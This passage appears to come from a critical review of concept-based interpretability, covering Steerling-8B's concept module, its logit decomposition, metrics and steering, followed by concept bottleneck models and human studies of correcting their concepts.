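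In a separate study, nine people looked at lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given concept label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their judgements and noise in 17%. For 34 concepts, eight people then rated several possible names without knowing their sources. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written and 2.72 or less for names of related concepts. This is good evidence that Atlas names its clusters sensibly, but neither task tested whether a component of Steerling-8B represents the concept it is named for.

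Atlas is broader than a hand-written list, but its concepts still reflect particular choices. Science accounts for 38% of them because of what the corpus contains, and Mistral selected what to tag. In the position paper *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) points out that designers rarely make explicit whose concepts they are using, and warns that fixing the concepts too early could erase distinctions a model would otherwise learn.

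### Splitting a logit into three parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, instead of always predicting the next token. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and Madsen and colleagues also attached it to ordinary next-token models.

The module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head. The last layer produces a vector h for each position, and the output head multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

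The module estimates an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each named concept and multiplies it by a learned vector Kᵢ. The sum of these products is the known part, k̂. It does the same with 101,196 unnamed concepts to get the unknown part, û. Whatever remains is the residual:

ε = h − k̂ − û.

Because the output head is linear, the logit of token y splits into

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the row of W for that token. The known part splits further into one term, kᵢKᵢ·W_y, for each named concept.

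As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model is completing the sentence "The striker scored a …". The concept "association football" has an activation of 0.9, and its vector's product with the row for "goal" is 2.0, so it contributes 1.8. "Sports journalism" has an activation of 0.5 and a product of 0.4, so it contributes 0.2. If no other named concept is active, the known part is 2.0.

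| Next word | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| goal | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| penalty | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

The split is exact for both words, and it shows that the named concepts did not affect the choice between them. "Goal" is 2.7 times as probable as "penalty" only because of the difference in the residual. Someone who looked only at the strongest concepts for "goal" would see "association football" and miss the residual's role.

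The split is exact because Madsen and colleagues define the residual ε as h minus the other two parts. The three parts therefore always add up to h, and without an intervention the output head receives the same input as it would without the module. The split would be equally exact if the concepts had random names or random vectors. One can also split an ordinary model's logits exactly by training a sparse autoencoder on its last layer and keeping the reconstruction error as a third term. Steerling-8B differs in that training shapes h, the concepts and their vectors together.

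The module constrains the model much less than a strict bottleneck would. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving out the residual, which would force everything through the two channels, but the model lost so much capability that they kept the residual. The unknown channel can also carry anything the named concepts miss, like the free component in a CBTL.

### Training the module

The main loss is for wrong predictions of masked tokens. The other three losses apply to the module.

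The concept loss compares the activations with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, while the model has an activation for each token, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.64. It lets the model learn which tokens a concept belongs to, but doesn't require it to. A hundred tokens with activations of 0.01 also give 0.63, although the concept is barely active at any of them. The loss also treats every concept that Atlas didn't assign as absent, so when Atlas misses a concept that is present, the loss trains the component to mark it as absent.

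The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts. It trains the unknown channel to represent everything the labels don't cover, which shrinks the residual.

The independence loss discourages the unknown channel from repeating the known one by penalizing the covariance between every number in k̂ and every number in û. It would therefore penalize the case of (s, 0) and (0, s). Apart from a constant, it is the numerator of linear CKA, the similarity score in the CBTL's concept loss.

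The activations are unreliable early in training, so Madsen and colleagues often replace the known part with one built from the true labels. They reduce the share of replacements from 100% to 50% during the main training run, then to zero during a shorter second phase called mid-training. To discourage the model from depending on the residual, they also apply dropout to it, randomly setting some of it to zero, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. In mid-training, they limit each position to its 32 most active named concepts and 128 unnamed ones, so that an explanation has at most 160 terms besides the residual.

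### What the module costs

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 33,732 named concepts, so the matrices that detect these concepts and hold their vectors have 276 million parameters. The unnamed concepts add only about 54 million, because Madsen and colleagues build their vectors from 256 shared directions. As the vectors get wider, the module grows more slowly than the rest of the network, so with the same concepts it would make up less than 1% of a much larger model. It made up 89% of their smallest model, which had 10 million parameters outside the module.

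Labelling requires computation too. At two operations per parameter per token, running Atlas's small labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B. (This is a rough calculation and leaves out the work of building Atlas.)

To measure how much the concept module reduces accuracy, Madsen and colleagues compared next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module. They fixed several compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each, giving smaller models more text. They fitted a curve to the results at each budget to find the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law, L = aC^α, to these lowest losses, where L is the loss and C is the compute.

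| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

With ten times as much compute, the loss falls by 13% in ordinary next-token models and by 15% in those with concepts. In diffusion models, it falls by 11% without concepts and 15% with them. These results show no sign that adding concepts harms performance more at larger scales. But Madsen and colleagues think the steeper slopes are partly an artefact, because the large concept module worsens the smallest models' performance and so makes later improvement look faster.

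They describe the penalty for adding concepts as a small, fixed offset that holds across three orders of magnitude of compute, but their experiments can't show that much. The listed compute budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without concepts, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ with them, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, but there is no matching model without concepts to compare it with.

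Another fit estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For next-token models, it is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. It would be surprising if extra constraints lowered this loss so much. The 90% interval for the estimate with concepts is 0.49 to 1.59, so the fit is weak evidence about very large models. It did predict Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72.

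Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size, most of them trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions. The tests cover general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
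| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The Steerling-8B base model scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, which is consistent with the developer's claim of roughly 10%. That average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats, but it trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average of the others.

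Neither gap measures how much the concepts themselves lower performance. Steerling-8B saw less text than most of the other models, and Madsen and colleagues attribute some of its weaknesses to other decisions, such as masking too many tokens late in the main training run and including too little mathematics and code. Mid-training corrected both and raised the score on one set of mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. Separating these effects from that of the concepts would require comparing Steerling-8B with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data and schedule but without the module.

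### How Guide Labs measures interpretability

Madsen and colleagues report four metrics:

- Concept loss is the concept loss from training, measured on new text.
- Concept independence loss is the independence loss, also on new text.
- Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from the two channels instead of the residual, ignoring signs: (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|).
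- Known concept alignment measures whether a concept's vector raises the logits of related words. Mistral receives the concept's name and description along with the words it raises most, and rates the match from 1 to 5.

The table shows Steerling-8B's scores after each phase of training and two predictions for the mid-trained model. Both predictions are extrapolated from the small models, one using compute alone and the other using model size and number of tokens.

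| Metric | Predicted (compute) | Predicted (size, tokens) | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

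The concept contribution of 0.88 counts both named and unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that 88% of a prediction passes through named ones. In the football example, the contribution for "goal" is 3.5/4.0, or 0.875. If the known part were 0.1 and the unknown part 3.4, the logit and the contribution would stay the same, even though the named concepts contributed almost nothing. Madsen and colleagues describe a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand concepts, but three quarters have no name fixed before training.

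Ignoring signs can also inflate the contribution. If the known part is 10, the unknown part is −10 and the residual is 1, the contribution is 0.95, although the first two cancel out and the residual supplies the whole logit. Reporting the share of the named concepts alone, measured on the difference between the logits of the two most probable words, would be more informative.

The concept loss of 0.002 may not mean that Steerling-8B detects concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. Atlas's test data has about eight labels per chunk. If that is typical, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, without looking at the text, would score about 0.0023. Steerling-8B has to detect concepts from partly masked text, which makes a low loss harder to achieve. Still, precision and recall for individual concepts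 would be much better evidence that it detects them.

None of the four metrics measures leakage in the named components. Madsen and colleagues discuss this problem and give the example of a "sports" component that also encodes gender. The component's name would be incomplete even though its contribution to the logit would be exactly right.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

In the small models, all four metrics improved with compute, for both next-token and diffusion models. Compute alone explains between 50% and 75% of the variation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that models become easier to understand as they grow.

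Some of this improvement was expected, because training directly optimises most of the metrics. Two of them are training losses, and larger models usually reach lower losses. The reconstruction loss and the residual dropout both increase concept contribution. Only known concept alignment had no loss of its own in the small models, so its improvement is the most interesting result.

Even alignment may improve with scale simply because a wider space makes it easier to give each concept its own direction. The list of concepts stayed the same while the models grew, so the number of concepts per dimension fell from about 105 in the smallest model (33,732 concepts in 320 dimensions) to about eight in Steerling-8B. A larger model might also represent more things that the list leaves out, and a fixed list can't show whether that happens. Lengthening the list in proportion to the model's width could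 test this.

The independence loss is hard to compare across models because it depends on the size of the vectors. Halving every number in both channels divides the loss by 16 without making the channels any more independent. CKA avoids this by dividing by the size of each table.

The results for Steerling-8B are mixed. Its independence loss was better than the fit based on compute predicted, and Madsen and colleagues emphasise this comparison. But the fit based on size and tokens explains the small models better (94% of the variation, compared with 75%), and the loss was two and a half times worse than that fit predicted. Alignment was lower than both fits predicted.

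More training did not steadily improve the metrics either. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then fell. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavy masking and the switch from true labels to predicted concepts. Mid-training lowered this loss, but instruction tuning, which produces the version most people would use, raised it by 85%, leaving it higher than at the end of any other phase. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, with a fixed list and recipe, bigger models do better on the losses the recipe targets.

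### Steering with the concept vectors

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a concept's vector to its hidden state. Other researchers have steered ordinary models with vectors they extract after training, but in Steerling-8B the vectors are already parameters of the model. Madsen and colleagues add the chosen vector at every masked position, from a certain layer onwards. They scale it so that the largest direct effect on any word's logit is the same for every concept.

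They tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and separately for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
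| Steering, main training only | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score only matched the score for prompting, which was measured on the model before mid-training. After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added their vectors. The researchers link this problem to less frequent concepts.

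Mid-training therefore included four short practice phases, in which the researchers added a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept and trained the module to activate it. They also trained the output head to favour words typical of the concept. In a controlled comparison, the practice raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, so most of the gain in expressing concepts after the main run came from other changes in mid-training.

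The practice also changes what the metrics mean for the finished model. Training the output head to favour a concept's typical words is close to training directly for known concept alignment. Once the module has learned to respond to an added vector, a high activation after steering is no longer evidence that the module would detect the concept in ordinary text.

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues subtract its vector and also lower the logits of the words it promotes. They change only the logits that the concept raises, because its vector also lowers the logits of some unrelated words, and subtracting the concept's whole contribution raises them. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" in this way promoted "problem" and "breakpoints".

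### The layers below the split

The transformer layers that compute h before the split have no named components. If the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the split might show that a concept such as "French cities" raised the logit for "Paris", but not how the model derived "Paris" from "France".

The concept may not even be a reason for the choice. A well-aligned vector for "French cities" points towards words such as "Paris", so a vector h that favours "Paris" for any reason will tend to point in a similar direction. The concept then describes the word the model was about to produce, not the calculation behind it. The same would be true of a mathematics answer, where "arithmetic" could contribute to a right or a wrong digit.

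Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Their guarantee covers only the final step. If kᵢ changes by δ and everything else stays fixed, including the residual, the logit changes by exactly δKᵢ·W_y. Recomputing the residual from h would cancel the change. The guarantee also applies only to the current token. If the change leads to a different word, the lower layers process that word, and the split can't be used to predict what follows.

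They also argue that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations more stable than those of methods applied after training, which can find different features in each run. But two models with the same list could still divide the same logit among different concepts if they were trained from different random starting points. Shani proposes stability across such runs as one test of whether a model really represents a concept, and notes that researchers have mostly applied this test to methods used after training. One could test a concept module this way by training two small models on the same data and comparing each named concept's contributions on the same text.

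## Using the layer to explain and correct predictions

A linear predictor's score is a sum with one term for each concept, so a user can read off what each concept contributed. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the model gives the three concepts values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The score is

2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.0,

which a sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.88. The first concept contributes 1.8 and is the main reason for the prediction. If the user can see that the second concept is present and changes its value to 1, the score falls to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77.

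The same sum can show what would have changed the model's answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not found the joint space too narrow. In the three-concept example, no single change brings the probability below 0.5. Setting the first concept to 0 leaves it at 0.55, but also setting the second to 1 lowers it to 0.35.

The size of a term depends partly on the scale used for concept values. Some models use −1 for "absent" and 1 for "present", so that an absent concept also counts as evidence. Rewriting the example on that scale, with halved weights and a constant of 0.75, leaves the prediction unchanged, but the second concept's term changes from −0.2 to +0.3. Marking this concept as present lowers the score by 0.8 on either scale, so the effect of a change is safer to report than the size of a term.

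None of this explains why the first concept has a value of 0.9. The encoder that produced the number is an ordinary neural network, and it may have used the wrong part of the image or leaked other information into the value.

### How many concepts people can use

Three terms are easy to read, but the bird model has 112. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows a 37-term explanation of why a model labelled a photograph "bedroom", with terms ranging from +4.2 for "bed" to −0.1 for "flower".

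One study tested concept-based explanations on 125 people. Participants recognised an average of 72% of the concepts in an image when there were eight concepts, but only 57% when there were 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. The explanations also did little to help people predict the model's answers. Participants were right 65% of the time with eight concepts and 60% of the time with example images instead, a small difference given how much individuals varied.

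Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A model that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably isn't relying on toilets to recognise bathrooms. This objection is strongest against explanations of models that are already trained. In a strict bottleneck, the prediction depends entirely on the concepts, so a concept that is hard to learn lowers the model's accuracy or encourages leakage.

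### Correcting the x-ray and bird models

A user corrects a CBM by entering a new number for a concept's value. To measure how much such corrections help, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knows a concept's true value. Correcting a CBTL requires activation patching, and steering Steerling-8B requires adding a concept's vector.

For the x-rays, they first corrected each finding separately on held-out data and ranked the findings by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. They then corrected the findings for the test images in that order. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model started slightly worse than the others but did best once all ten findings were correct, as expected, since its predictor was trained on true values.

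Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they add that only a study with people could establish this. The simulated expert was not unrealistically good, since most of the true values came from a single radiologist rather than a panel.

Koh and colleagues also replaced the x-ray model's three-layer predictor with a linear one, whose output is easier to explain because it is a weighted sum of the concepts. The model was about as accurate as before, but corrections helped it less, and the researchers don't know why.

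On the bird task, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour attribute. They chose the groups at random and had to correct several to produce a large gain. The sequential and joint bird models pass on logits, which have no obvious value for "present", so they set present attributes to the 95th percentile of the training logits and absent ones to the 5th. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that this can worsen a prediction even when the user agrees with the model. For example, if "black wings" has a logit of 8 and the 95th percentile is 5, confirming the attribute weakens the evidence for it. Corrections worked better in the less accurate joint model that passed on probabilities.

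### Which concept to check first

An expert's time is limited, so it matters which concepts she checks. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing them. The simplest picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Another estimates how much the prediction would change if a concept turned out to be absent and how much if it turned out to be present, then averages the two changes, weighted by their probabilities.

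These rules can start with different concepts. In the three-concept example, the values 0.2 and 0.8 are equally uncertain, so the first rule would start with the second or third concept. The expected changes, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), are 0.036, 0.011 and 0.002, so the second rule would start with the first concept. Its value is the least uncertain, but an error there would affect the prediction most.

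Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error on the bird photographs when they corrected attributes in random order, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain ones. The advantage was smaller when they corrected whole groups of attributes, as Koh and colleagues had done. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. Estimating the expected change requires 226 runs of the predictor for 112 attributes, but this is normally far less of a burden than asking an expert for corrections. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult images got more of them, also helped.

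The rule for choosing which concept to correct next can also be learned. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) describes a small network that makes this choice from the current concept values and a record of which concepts the user has already corrected. The network is trained to imitate another policy's choices on training examples.

The choice of concepts affects how useful corrections are. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method for choosing concepts that matter to an agent's decisions. The researchers deliberately undertrained the agents, then corrected a random subset of the concepts. After correction, reward was higher with this method than with the alternatives, by 87% in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, and by 40% in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The gains were only 4% and 0.5% in the video games Pong and Boxing.

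### Why the bird results are optimistic

In Shin and colleagues' experiments, the error on the bird photographs fell to zero when every attribute was corrected. This is unsurprising because the corrected values are the majority-vote labels for each species, so entering all 112 effectively identifies the species.

Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones, and a person looking at a photograph of one of these might enter "white". Shin and colleagues found that this correct entry can lead the model to the wrong species, because only "black", the value for most black terns, helps.

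Hidden body parts cause another problem. If "black wings" is set to 0 because the wings are out of frame, the model receives the same value as it would for wings that aren't black. Koh and colleagues write in their main text that they corrected only visible attributes, but in their appendix they write that they set the attributes of hidden parts to 0. Shin and colleagues tested setting them to 0 on photographs where the model had already predicted every attribute correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

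Results were worse on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concepts labelled by dermatologists. Even with every concept corrected, the error stayed at around 29%. With sequential or joint training, corrections increased the average error, whichever rule was used to select concepts for correction. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list is too limited and that leakage contributes.

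### Corrections on unfamiliar data

Corrections should help most on inputs unlike the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that some of the most accurate designs respond badly to corrections on such inputs.

One experiment compared an ordinary CBM with a concept embedding model (CEM) on clean images and on images with random noise added. As more concepts were corrected, the CBM's accuracy on noisy images converged to its accuracy on clean ones. The CEM remained significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected.

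The difference comes from what a correction replaces. In the CBM, marking "black wings" as present sets a unit to 1 for any photograph, so a fully corrected noisy image gives the predictor the same input as a clean one. In the CEM, the correction selects the vector for "present", but the network has computed that vector from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that helps on familiar images becomes harmful on unfamiliar ones.

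One proposed minimum standard for corrections is that, once a user has corrected some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. If the model is less accurate than that, ignoring the image would give better predictions.

MixCEM gives each concept a fixed vector plus an adjustment computed from the image. It multiplies the adjustment by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.5 the adjustment disappears, while at p = 0.99 about 92% of it remains. The MixCEM paper reports that the model is accurate on familiar images and also responds well to corrections on unfamiliar ones. The method relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar images, as it was in the paper's noise experiment. If a shift in the data made the model confidently wrong, most of the adjustment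 would remain.

### Two studies with people

All these experiments simulated the person making the corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, instead gave CBMs to 705 people and collected 6,959 classifications. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

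Each model had six concepts, three associated with each answer. The email concepts included time pressure and requests to reply, and the sparrow concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. The researchers assigned participants to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label only, the label with the detected concepts, or the same information with concepts they could switch on and off. When a participant switched a concept, the model updated its label.

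Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten. The table shows participants' average accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. In the sparrow study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. Their advantage over the label-only group was not significant, so together the studies are weak evidence that concepts help more than a label alone.

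The best evidence that showing people the concepts helps comes from emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and participants who could edit the concepts had no significant advantage.

The concepts did not offer the same protection in the sparrow study. When the model was right, participants' accuracy was 74% without support, 85% with the label, 90% with non-editable concepts and 89% with editable concepts. Combined with the overall scores, these figures imply that when the model was wrong, participants were right about 69% of the time without support, about 50% with non-editable concepts and 60% with editable ones. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they suggest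 that a plausible explanation can also make people accept a wrong label.

Accepting every label would have given a score of 80%, so people with concepts beat the model by only two or three points. The email model's accuracy on its full test set was 92.3%. If participants had seen mistakes at that lower rate and responded to right and wrong labels as they did in the study, they would have scored about 85%, well below the model alone. (The researchers deliberately included difficult emails, so people would probably do better on ordinary ones.)

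### How participants edited the concepts

Participants mostly edited concepts that the model got wrong. In the email study, they changed 22% of wrongly detected concepts and 9% of correct ones, compared with 33% and 5% in the sparrow study. The average participant made about 7 edits across the ten emails in the first study and 10 across the ten birds in the second.

Editing was associated with more accurate answers only for the sparrows, where accuracy was 88% on birds with at least one edit and 79% on the others. For emails, accuracy was 82% with edits and 83% without. These comparisons don't show that editing improved accuracy, because participants chose when to edit and may have done so when the features were easiest to see.

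About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the remaining participants' accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). But excluding them makes the comparison unfair, because it removes people who may have been less engaged from one group and leaves similar people in the other.

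Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't fully explain the result because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study. Their supplementary tables weaken that argument. In the sparrow study, the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of the unaided group. In the email study, it raised them from 1.65 to 2.04 times, although editing an email's concepts did not improve accuracy. Much of the gain could therefore come from who remained in the group. The comparison that includes everyone, 83% against 79%, is the safer estimate.

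In the sparrow study, the researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants before the analysis, mostly for failing attention checks. Of those who failed, 130 were in the group without support. If the people who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the study may understate the benefit of support.

### Confidence and trust

Support did not affect participants' confidence about emails. In the sparrow study, people who could edit the concepts were more confident than people without support (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6).

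Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three supported groups in either study. However, participants who had edited at least one concept agreed less than the label-only group with one of the questionnaire's eight statements, that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating was 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their ratings, though the same selection problem applies.

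An exploratory analysis of the sparrow study covered cases where the label was right but some concepts were wrong. Each additional concept error lowered participants' odds of answering correctly by 28% when they couldn't edit the concepts, but there was no such decline when they could. The two trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant on its own. If the finding holds up, letting people fix a wrong concept may stop them from rejecting a correct label because of it.

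### When the concepts helped

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and users interact with the model. The sparrow task fits this description better than the email task. Two annotators initially agreed on 90% of the sparrow concept labels, compared with 74% for the emails. But the tasks differ in several ways, so two studies can't show which difference mattered.

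The quality of the concept detectors is one such difference. On the email test set, the attachment component detected only 7% of the emails labelled as asking the recipient to open an attachment. The sparrow detectors were also uneven, and two had misleading names. The component shown to participants as "crested head" had learned from labels for a brown crown, and the one shown as "warm-coloured eyebrow" had learned from labels for the colour of the nape (the back of the neck). A participant who corrected the crest therefore changed a value that the predictor had learned to use as evidence of crown colour.

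The instructions may also explain some of the benefit. Participants in the concept groups read a list that defined each feature and gave the answer it supported, for example that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. The other groups did not get this list, so only the concept groups received a short lesson in the task along with an explanation of the model. Giving the same list to people without AI support would show how much of the improvement came from the lesson.
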